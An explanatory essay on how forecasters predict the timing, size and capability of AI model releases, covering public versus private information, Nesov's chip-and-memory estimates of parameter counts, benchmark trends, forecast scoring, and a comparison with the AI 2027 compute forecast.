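# How Forecasters' Access to Information Shapes Predictions of AI Model Releases

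## What is being forecast, and what forecasters can know

Forecasters of AI model releases try to predict when companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI will release their next systems, how big those systems will be and what they will be able to do. Investors, government planners and people who study the risks of AI use these forecasts, which often disagree. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model well ahead of its earlier ones. One forecaster wrote in *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) that they had "completely failed to anticipate this", while Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), judged the model only slightly above expectation.

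Forecasters can disagree like this because one knew something the other did not, because they read the same facts differently, or because they answered different questions without noticing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement about AI timelines to loose definitions. They also find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They study the arrival of human-level AI, which is much less clearly defined than the release of the next model, but a release is also less well defined than it looks.

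### Four questions in one

"When will the next model come?" mixes together two questions about dates, one about size and one about capability.

A model's completion date is the day a lab has it trained and working in-house, and its release date is the day outsiders can use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) discloses that many partner organisations had also been using the model for several weeks by the time it was announced. Anthropic decided against general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The outcome of a bet that "Mythos will be out by the end of April" could therefore depend on whether access for a few dozen selected organisations counts as "out". Anthropic released a later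 model in two versions. General users got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

A shortage of suitable hardware can also separate the two dates. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of posts on AI hardware and model size, Nesov imagined OpenAI and xAI each finishing a very large model in January 2026. He estimated that xAI, which had fewer users, would have enough suitable machines to offer its model to all of them at a reasonable price, while OpenAI would have to ration its model through high prices or usage limits.

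Two common measures of a model's size are training compute and parameter count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nesov puts OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its GPT-4.5, trained in 2024, at about 3 × 10²⁶, or fifteen times as much. Parameters are the numbers stored in a model, which training adjusts. Many current models use only some of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), so forecasters distinguish total parameters from active ones. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The arithmetic needed per token grows with the active parameters, so a company's training compute limits how many it can sensibly use. Memory limits the total, because the machines that run the model have to hold all its parameters.

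The training section of the Mythos Preview system card describes the data sources but does not give the model's training compute or parameter count. Outsiders have estimated these from what they know of Anthropic's computing supply. Greenblatt and Nesov both suggest around 10²⁷ FLOP, and Nesov guesses 10 trillion total parameters.

Capability is harder to put in one number. One widely used measure is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by a forecaster now at METR, explains that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. The five hours measure the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish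 them much sooner.

The success rate attached to a time-horizon forecast is easy to overlook. After the Mythos announcement, *Over eight months of progress in two* gave a rough extrapolation of 87 hours for the model's time horizon at 50% success, while Greenblatt expected about 3.5 hours at 80% success. Because the success rates differ, a reader who compared the two numbers directly would badly misjudge the gap between the forecasts.

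The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and a combined index avoids much of that problem. Anthropic computes its own version from a different set of tests, some of them internal, and the two scales do not match. Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, at 155. Anthropic published its scores in a chart without a table, so Greenblatt measured distances on the chart and estimated 152.6 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Because the scales differ, subtracting Epoch's 155 from Anthropic's 161 does not give a valid measure of the improvement between the two models.

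A forecast can be right on one of the four questions and wrong on another. Suppose that in late 2024 someone predicted that OpenAI would soon release a very large new model that would lead the field in coding. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was indeed very large. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI itself was believed to have found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That forecaster would have been right about date and size but wrong about capability. Anyone who then extended the size trend to GPT-5 would have been wrong about size, because each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before and GPT-5 broke the pattern.

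### Who knows what

Anyone can read benchmark results, company announcements and system cards. Epoch AI collects and analyses much of this material for free; its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* counts four new data explorers and 38 short data analyses that year. But public information goes out of date quickly, so two people who rely on it may not know the same things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. One question was about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Some participants seem to have started from a best score of 55% and others from about 72%, probably because the organisers updated the reference figure several weeks after the survey opened to include OpenAI's o3 model. The survey also gave participants a total for company revenue of $4.7 billion, calculated using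 an August figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

Public scores also depend on what companies choose to publish, so forecasting them partly means forecasting those choices. Many participants in the same survey expected labs to withhold high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, to avoid scrutiny. The median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low mainly because participants misjudged the labs' incentives and failed to extend existing trends.

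Forecasters have less equal access to data on hardware supply. They want to know how many AI chips each company has, how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the fast memory beside a chip that holds the model while it runs) those chips carry, how the chips link together in racks, and how much electricity the data centres can draw. Companies rarely publish this in full. Even The New York Times had to rely on estimates from the research groups Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and Cleanview, in a passage that the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly* reproduces.

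Epoch AI publishes some of its estimates for free, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm specialising in chips and data centres, sells fourteen detailed industry models to institutional customers. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* provides quarterly figures on chip shipments and memory since 2021, forecasts to 2030, and an estimate of the chips each large customer already has. For another product, the firm tracks more than 5,000 data centres using permits, property records, power data and satellite images. A subscription to the firm's newsletter, which has over 284,000 monthly readers, includes none of these datasets.

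Some paid information becomes public anyway. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov estimates Anthropic's computing power partly from a podcast in which Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Anthropic would pass 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Combining that remark with known contracts and past growth, Nesov estimates about 3 gigawatts. This is reasonable without the underlying data, though a SemiAnalysis customer could presumably check the number.

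Better data would not settle every dispute. Under Greenblatt's post, a commenter disagreed with Nesov about which chips OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to run on. The commenter cited Epoch AI's free estimates, in which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier at the time, overtook the older H100s in the third quarter of 2025, and asked whether Nesov had better data, perhaps from SemiAnalysis. Nesov replied with an argument about incentives, that a flagship model has to run on all available chips when chips are scarce, but the commenter did not accept the premise or the conclusion.

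Forecasters can also use traces and leaks of unreleased models. Before Mythos Preview was publicly announced, leaked material pointed to a new tier of Anthropic models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the existing Opus tier. Executives at rival companies also give hints. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters, which may be informed gossip or a guess.

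Leaks are often ambiguous even when they are genuine. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed slides that listed a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters. The commenter who had argued with Nesov about chips took this as strong evidence of GPT-5's size, because the slides also listed text-length limits that matched GPT-5's. Nesov thought the figure was left over from the original GPT-4, which was rumoured to be about that size. The commenter later pointed out that Huang's older slides had used 1.8 trillion, not 2 trillion.

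Knowledge inside the labs is the hardest for outsiders to get, and some insiders have more of it than others. Anthropic's staff were the first to know about Mythos Preview. The named launch partners, who also had access, included Google and Microsoft, at least one of which is a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations received access too. Government bodies and other outside testers examined the model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also gave external reviewers extra detail, withheld from everyone else, about the research advance behind the jump in capability.

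Some inside knowledge reaches the public later, usually as a summary. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, technical employees reported feeling about four times as productive with the model as with no AI help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used that result, together with a private estimate from Greenblatt. Forecasters outside the labs can therefore base their forecasts partly on evidence from inside a lab.

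Even insiders who have used the next model may know little about the one after it. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it did not know whether the faster improvement it had measured with Mythos Preview would continue.

### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome, such as a 70% chance that a company releases its next model by 30 June. Unlike a date alone, it shows how sure the forecaster is. For a quantity such as a benchmark score or a number of months, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values and describe the range with percentiles. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, or 50th percentile.

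Greenblatt, for example, recalled expecting Mythos Preview to be a jump equal to six or seven months of ordinary AI progress beyond Opus 4.6. After the announcement, Greenblatt estimated the actual jump at about eight months and placed it near the 65th percentile of that earlier expectation, meaning Greenblatt would have given a smaller jump roughly a 65% chance. Redwood Research published the post before the announcement, but Greenblatt admits not having written this expectation down and asks readers to discount it accordingly.

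"Median" also has a second meaning. In a survey, it usually means the middle answer when all the participants' answers are put in order. That number can be very accurate even when most of the individual answers are far off, and it doesn't show how confident any participant was.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, measured over many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them occur. Calibration can't be judged from one release, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

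A forecast's Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in several areas during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings went up, so the scores are (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12, for an average of about 0.26. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody by, but they show how one confident miss can offset two better forecasts. Surprisal, which uses the logarithm of the probability instead, penalizes confident misses even more.

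### Four approaches

Some forecasters use a company's chips, memory and data centres to estimate what size of model it could train and serve, and by when. Others extrapolate from public benchmark results, such as time horizons and ECI scores. Insiders predict from models they have already used or plans they have seen. Traders on betting markets bet on release dates, and because insiders can trade too, the prices can reflect any of these kinds of information.

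## Forecasting from chips, memory and data centres

A company needs chips to train a model and finished data centres to offer it to a large user base. Chips, memory and data centres take years to order and build, so people who know what a company has ordered can often work out something about its future models before it announces them. They mostly learn how large a model could be and how early it could be widely released, since the company can still build a smaller one or release it later.

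Vladimir Nesov has developed this approach in public posts and comments since 2025. Nesov estimates how many active parameters a company's training compute can support, how many total parameters its machines can hold, and when enough of those machines will be running.

### From power to parameters

Nesov's compute estimate for the largest models of 2026 starts with electricity. Nesov estimates that each leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 for all its work, including serving users. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, might have received 300 megawatts of that. This would power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either set would do roughly the same amount of arithmetic.

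An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. No training run keeps its chips at their peak rate, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nesov assumes 40% utilisation and a run of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds:

200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Estimates of training compute depend on the number format they assume. The same chips do half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, which is probably why Nesov has estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one place and about 6 × 10²⁶ in another.

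To get from compute to model size, Nesov uses a standard approximation, that training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. A lab then has to decide how to divide its compute between a larger model and more text. Meta's experiments for its Llama 3 405B model suggest about 40 tokens per parameter for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Research on models that use about an eighth of their parameters at a time suggests a ratio three times higher, so Nesov uses 120. With N for the number of active parameters, a round 10²⁷ FLOP gives:

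10²⁷ = 6 × N × 120N = 720N², so N ≈ 1.2 × 10¹²

That implies a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters, trained on about 140 trillion tokens. The slightly higher compute estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP gives 1.3 trillion active parameters. If the model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, it has about 10 trillion in total.

The estimated active-parameter count scales with the square root of compute, so an error in the compute estimate causes a proportionally smaller error in the parameter count. In the SemiAnalysis article *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give 30% as a good rule of thumb for utilisation when training on Nvidia chips. Replacing Nesov's 40% with 30% cuts the compute estimate by a quarter but the active-parameter estimate by only about 13%.

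The total parameter count is much less certain. Under Greenblatt's post, a commenter asked why the leading American models would still have eight total parameters per active one when Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, has about thirty and many others have about twenty. At a ratio of thirty, the same training run would imply about 40 trillion total parameters. Nesov replied that Chinese companies use more total parameters to compensate for lacking the compute to train models with many active ones, whereas a company with plenty of compute would rather use more active parameters. This seems plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

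Epoch AI has pointed out that when serving users becomes a large part of a model's cost, labs can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the best ratio for training implies. Meta did this with Llama 3, using more compute to train its 70-billion-parameter model than it had used for the Llama 2 model of the same size. Nesov thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o was also smaller than its training compute would suggest.

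Even the power figures can mislead someone who hears only one of them. In a podcast interview, Dylan Patel spoke of Anthropic passing 2 gigawatts, but elsewhere in the interview Patel gave a figure of five or six gigawatts. The larger figure includes machines that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Nesov interprets only the smaller figure as computing that Anthropic controls and could use for training.

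### How large a model the machines can hold

A company that serves a large model processes many users' requests together. Together, these requests use nearly all of the model's parameters, so the chips have to read the whole model each time they add a token to the answers. They also have to read the KV cache, a stored record of each conversation so far. The parameters and cache have to be held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), spread over chips that can exchange data quickly. A scale-up system is a group of chips linked closely enough to serve a model almost as one machine.

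Nvidia's older H100 servers link eight chips and have 0.64 terabytes of HBM. Its GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 chips and has about 14 terabytes. Nesov's rule of thumb is to use half the memory for the parameters and leave the rest for the KV cache. Half the memory of two racks is about 14 terabytes, which holds about 28 trillion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each. The exact capacity is a little lower, and Nesov rounds the result down to 27 trillion. Storing each parameter in eight bits, which may preserve quality better, would halve that number.

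A company can place successive parts of a model on successive racks, but by Nesov's estimate more than two racks would be too slow, because every request has to pass through all of them. Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. A model can predict a few tokens ahead and check them together, which Nesov assumes triples the speed, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 chip needs 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory. With half the memory holding parameters, each rack adds 12 milliseconds to the pass, and reading the KV cache adds another 12 however many racks there are. A pass therefore takes 36 milliseconds with two racks and 48 with three.

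This calculation gives a lower limit for the GB300 than for its predecessor, the GB200. The GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of memory but reads it no faster than the GB200 rack does. Reading one rack's memory takes 36 milliseconds, which leaves no time to read a second rack's, so the limit is 20 trillion parameters. A forecaster who looked only at memory capacity would have expected the newer rack to allow larger models at the same speed.

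Nesov expects models to be no larger than the smaller of two limits, the memory limit and the size that training compute supports. Memory was the tighter limit in 2024, when the largest training runs could have supported a model of about 4.2 trillion parameters but servers could comfortably hold little more than 1 trillion. For 2026, the compute calculation gives 10 trillion, well below the memory limit on either of Nvidia's new racks.

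### Why a new system takes about two years to matter

Nvidia planned to release the GB200 rack in 2024, but the first announcements of meaningful cloud access came around spring 2025. Nesov estimates that cloud access generally follows first deliveries by six to nine months, and that companies need another 12 to 18 months to install enough machines for a large user base. By these estimates, a system first delivered in 2024 would support a widely used flagship model in 2026.

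SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts just to serve its users in September 2025, but the best-known GB200 sites it might use were a 200-megawatt first phase in Abilene, Texas, and the 300-megawatt Fairwater data centres that Microsoft was building. Nesov expected Abilene to reach 1 gigawatt around the summer of 2026. Until then, OpenAI's main model also had to run on older servers, so Nesov inferred that GPT-5 was fairly small, though others dispute this.

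When a commenter asked whether faulty or redesigned parts caused the delay, Nesov answered that the main cause was the limited capacity of factories, builders and installers. Suppliers take many months, sometimes up to two years, to make the parts for a large buildout, so the first fifth of the machines is ready well before the rest even when production goes smoothly.

A company can still use these early machines for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from practising tasks, while it waits for enough machines to serve everyone. It could also release the finished model early and ration it, as Nesov imagined OpenAI doing. So the buildout is better evidence about when a model can become a mass-market product than about when it is finished or first available.

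OpenAI probably released GPT-4.5 too early in this sense. Nesov calculates that a model of the size implied by GPT-4.5's compute would have needed five of Nvidia's eight-chip B200 servers, which would have limited it to about 44 tokens per second at best.

### Google's head start

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has linked them in large groups since 2017. Its 2025 chip, Ironwood, has about as much memory as a GB200 chip. But the smallest Ironwood group that Nesov considers has 256 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, so it holds about 50 terabytes. Google can link as many as 9,216 chips. Unlike the chips in Nvidia's rack, each TPU doesn't have an equally fast path to every other one, and Nesov suspects that this keeps the practical limit on model size well below 100 trillion parameters.

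Nesov's estimates from late 2025, before later revisions, looked roughly like this:

| System | HBM per scale-up system | First available | Enough for a widely used flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium | 8 TB | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 racks | 14 and 20 TB | Spring 2025 | Mid to late 2026 |
| Google Ironwood | About 50 TB | 2025 | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack | About 150 TB | Planned for late 2027 | Late 2028 to 2029 |

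Anthropic shared in this advantage because it could buy and rent TPUs. Patel and colleagues describe an agreement for a million Ironwood chips, of which Anthropic would buy 400,000 and rent 600,000 through Google's cloud. The chips together needed more than a gigawatt. Anthropic had trained its 4.5 models partly on TPUs, while OpenAI had not deployed any by late November 2025. Google couldn't install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of power. Negotiating with a new data-centre supplier could take it up to three years.

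SemiAnalysis says it told paying clients in early August 2025 that TPU orders for 2026 had risen sharply, and in early September that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. The firm is advertising its own foresight, but if its account is right, its clients knew the key fact about a month before people who relied on announcements.

### The size of Mythos Preview

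Nesov used both calculations to guess that Claude Mythos Preview had 10 trillion total parameters. In March 2026, when outsiders had only rumours of an Anthropic model above Opus, Nesov reasoned that Anthropic had probably sized Opus 4 for Amazon's Trainium 2 racks. These have 6 terabytes of memory, and half of that holds 3 trillion parameters at eight bits each. Nesov also thought Anthropic probably didn't yet have enough Ironwood chips to justify a model in the tens of trillions. A model of about 10 trillion would be clearly larger than Opus but smaller than that.

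After the announcement, Nesov estimated the model's size from training compute. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would support up to 1.2 trillion active parameters, but Nesov thought Anthropic might have stopped at about 800 billion, because each extra active parameter makes every token more expensive. Nesov also thought it relevant that Elon Musk had said xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters. Nesov argued that xAI competes mainly through scale, so it would have trained larger models if its rivals had.

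Prices are weak evidence of a model's size. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for the later Mythos 5, twice its price for Opus 4.6. The cost of processing input grows roughly with the number of active parameters, and Nesov thinks Mythos 5 probably has at most twice as many as Opus 4.6. But profit margins may differ between the models, so the price ratio needn't match the size ratio. It would be hard to rule out a total of 5 or 20 trillion parameters on this evidence.

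### Dated forecasts and a changed schedule

In late 2025 Nesov used these estimates to forecast that Google and Anthropic might have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters at the end of 2026 or the start of 2027. These would be about ten times larger than the flagships of late 2025. Nesov expected OpenAI to catch up for part of 2026, as its GB200 and GB300 racks came into service, and then fall behind again until late 2028 or 2029. The OpenAI forecast would no longer apply if the company got access to TPUs or another alternative at gigawatt scale.

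The end date depended on when Nvidia would launch the Rubin Ultra NVL576, a 600-kilowatt rack also called Kyber. Data Center Dynamics had reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to launch it in the second half of 2027. Adding the usual lag gives late 2028 or 2029. Nesov later speculated that Nvidia might reach Kyber's scale sooner by linking eight of its existing racks into one scale-up system in time for the 2027 buildout.

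After Nvidia's conference in March 2026, SemiAnalysis published a report that made this unlikely. The firm expected Nvidia to make the eight-rack system only in low volume for testing, and large optical links between racks to arrive in quantity with Feynman, the following generation of chips. Nesov dropped the faster schedule and went back to forecasting that Kyber would be Nvidia's first major step up in memory, with a full buildout in 2028, and that Google would keep its advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until then. The passages behind this correction were in the free part of the report, so Nesov could have made it without a subscription.

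Nvidia's product names make the change easy to misread. In 2025, Nvidia counted each piece of silicon and called a single Kyber rack "NVL576". By March 2026 it was counting whole packages, so the single Kyber rack had become "NVL144", and "NVL576" now meant eight older-style racks. Someone who searched for news of NVL576 and found that it was now a test product might wrongly conclude that Nvidia had abandoned the rack in the original forecast.

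### Projections to 2031

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* extends the calculation by several years. The table shows parameters in trillions, and the last column gives Nesov's limit for serving a model at up to 80 tokens per second with four-bit parameters.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
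| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 | 2,900 (2030 hardware) |

The first row's estimate of 10 trillion parameters is lower than Nesov's earlier one. In late 2025, Nesov thought tens of trillions possible by the end of 2026, based mainly on what TPUs could hold. The newer estimate is based on training compute, and the table doesn't reach 30 trillion until 2027.

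Most of the eightfold jump in total parameters between 2027 and 2028 comes from a change in model design, since active parameters only about double. Nesov assumes that Kyber racks will lead labs to move from eight total parameters per active one to thirty, because models with more total parameters learn more from the same training compute. In 2027, a model with that higher ratio would have about 96 trillion parameters, too many for the machines then in service.

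A shortage of text also increases the model sizes in Nesov's forecast. Nesov assumes that labs have at most 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data. The 2027 model would ideally use 350 trillion, 1.75 times as much. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly between enlarging the model and repeating the data, so the lab makes the model 1.32 times larger and goes through the data 1.32 times (1.32 is the square root of 1.75). By 2031, this adjustment makes the model about four times larger than it would be with unlimited data.

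Much larger models wouldn't necessarily bring much larger gains in ability. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model might surpass the 2026 one by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The 2031 model's lead over the 2028 one would be smaller.

The dates are probably optimistic. Nesov assumes here that a buildout is far enough along one year after a system's release, whereas the posts from 2025 allowed about two years. And in July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that problems making a large circuit board had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia had also cancelled a stopgap that joined two racks back to back, after its largest customers objected. Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact," but didn't specify which version.

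If SemiAnalysis is right, companies that depend on Nvidia probably won't have enough Kyber racks for a widely used 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028. They could still train with the same compute and keep the older ratio of eight to one. Nesov's method then gives a model of about 75 trillion parameters, which would just fit in the Rubin racks due before Kyber. A one-year delay in one rack would therefore cut the projected size by about two-thirds.

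### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress accelerating rapidly as AI systems take over AI research. Its hardware estimates come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean starts with world chip production and expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of advanced packaging, the process that joins chips to their memory, to limit its growth to about 1.65 times a year. Dean expects better chips to raise the growth in total computing power to 2.25 times a year. The leading company is also expected to take a growing share, so its own computing power would grow 3.4 times a year.

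Dean and Nesov both treat memory as scarce, but Dean focuses on how it limits the number of chips the world can make, and Nesov on how it limits the size of the model a linked group of chips can serve. Nesov's limit hardly affects Dean's calculations for 2027, because they assume a specialised chip with almost 18 terabytes of memory, which easily fits a 10-trillion-parameter model.

Dean and Nesov make similar forecasts for electricity. Dean gives the leading company about 10 gigawatts in December 2027, and Nesov, relying on Patel, gives OpenAI and Anthropic about the same amount each. Their forecasts for training compute differ much more. Dean has a fictional model, Agent-2, reaching 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, while Nesov's 2027 model uses 6 × 10²⁷. The real gap is about twice as wide as it appears, because Dean counts 16-bit operations and Nesov counts eight-bit ones.

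Much of this gap comes from what each counts as a training run. Agent-2 trains for about a year and Nesov's model for three months. Dean's total also includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning, which takes 60% of the training budget in 2026, while Nesov counts only pretraining. Dean calls the division of compute between uses a best guess rather than an informed forecast. A good part of the gap therefore reflects different assumptions about how a company will use its chips, rather than different information about the chips themselves.

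Dean and Nesov differ on model size. Dean expects roughly 10 trillion active parameters in early 2027, while Nesov expects 3.8 trillion for that year. Dean then expects the leading model to shrink to about 2 trillion by the end of 2027, as automated research finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. Nesov's projections don't account for automated research speeding up progress, and Nesov warns that they apply only while current methods last.

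Nesov's view also changed. In 2025 Nesov found Dean's numbers fairly close to the highest estimates that hardware allowed, and thought models in late 2026 might reach at most 2 × 10²⁸ eight-bit FLOP. Nesov's 2026 estimate for those models is fifteen times lower. An upper limit and a best guess aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how far a lab's decisions can keep a model below the hardware limit.

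### Can more servers make up for small ones?

A commenter challenged the idea of a memory limit with the example of DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek generates the model's answers on groups of at least 40 servers with 320 chips. If these were 80-gigabyte H800s, as the commenter supposed, the smallest group had 25.6 terabytes of memory, though no single server had more than 0.64 terabytes. Nesov had expected companies to wait for new racks to overcome the memory limit, but DeepSeek had apparently overcome it through engineering.

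DeepSeek did it by spreading out the model's experts, which are separate blocks of parameters. Each token uses only a few of them. Every chip holds one expert, and the network carries each token to the chips that hold its experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a smaller arrangement for the same model, with 144 chips in 18 servers. In both arrangements, tokens have to cross between servers at nearly every one of the model's 61 layers.

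Nesov accepts that this works and says that a model doesn't have to fit in one scale-up system. The objection is to the cost in speed and money. DeepSeek's own engineers calculate the effect on speed in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and carries about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second:

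(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ (50 × 10⁹) ≈ 121 microseconds

To keep the chips busy, DeepSeek alternates between two batches of work, which doubles the time per layer to about 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, so the network alone limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. Inside a GB200 rack, bandwidth is eighteen times higher, at 900 gigabytes per second, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are calculated limits. Real systems are slower, though techniques such as predicting several tokens at once can raise the speed.

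Measured gains are smaller but still large. In *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, SemiAnalysis compared the 72-chip rack with eight-chip servers on a model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3. At 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as much output per chip. More memory can help even within a rack. In *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as much output as the GB200 on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

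These tests used models far smaller than Mythos Preview, which Nesov says has 10 trillion parameters. Nesov expects the penalty to grow with size, because models with more active parameters have to send more data for each token. DeepSeek already limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic. Slow output also delays reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text, so a lab may complete fewer rounds of training before release.

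The example weakens any claim that a company cannot release a model before its racks arrive, but not the narrower claim that a very large model will be slow or expensive until they do. How much that delays a release depends on what customers will pay and how long they will wait, and forecasters can't learn either from data on chips.

### Checking the forecasts in late 2026

The supply side of Nesov's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter and with twice the total computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The chips still have to be installed in data centres, so many will matter mostly for models in 2027 and later.

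OpenAI was not far behind in capability. In mid-November 2026, its GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nesov's forecast was wrong if read as a prediction that OpenAI would have weaker models throughout 2026.

But Nesov had forecast the size of OpenAI's flagship, and had allowed for the company to catch up during part of 2026. A strong OpenAI model in November is consistent with that forecast. It is also consistent with size mattering less than Nesov thinks, or with OpenAI getting more out of a smaller model, so the release does little to show which explanation is right. A harder test will come in 2027 and 2028, when Nesov expects OpenAI to fall behind in size again unless it finds an alternative to Nvidia's racks.

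Even then, outsiders may not be able to score the forecast directly. The leading American labs don't publish the parameter counts of their flagship models, so every size given for Mythos Preview, GPT-5 or their successors is an estimate. The same problem affects the forecast that Google and Anthropic would have models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026, though Nesov's own later figure of 10 trillion suggests it was too high or too early.

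Nesov has also used public prices to make a rough price forecast. The projected 2028 model has about six times as many active parameters as the 2026 one. Nesov expects arithmetic to cost about 1.8 times as much on the GB200 as on Rubin chips, so processing each token would cost about 3.3 times as much with the 2028 model. Applying that increase to the $10 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5 gives a price of $33. Nesov thinks the current price may include a gross margin of more than 70%, so a lab under pressure from competitors could charge much less for a model of the same size.

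## Forecasting from public benchmark trends

Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores can avoid guessing what a lab will do with its chips, which anyone forecasting from chips has to do. A model's score already reflects the compute, data, algorithms and staff time that went into it, so the past rise in scores includes their combined effect. If these inputs keep improving at about the same rate, scores should too, and a forecaster needs no private estimate of any of them.

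Perhaps the best argument for forecasting from public benchmark trends is in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, explains that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and that it can track capability directly. Even a forecaster who knew GPT-4.5's exact training compute would have had to guess how well the model could code.

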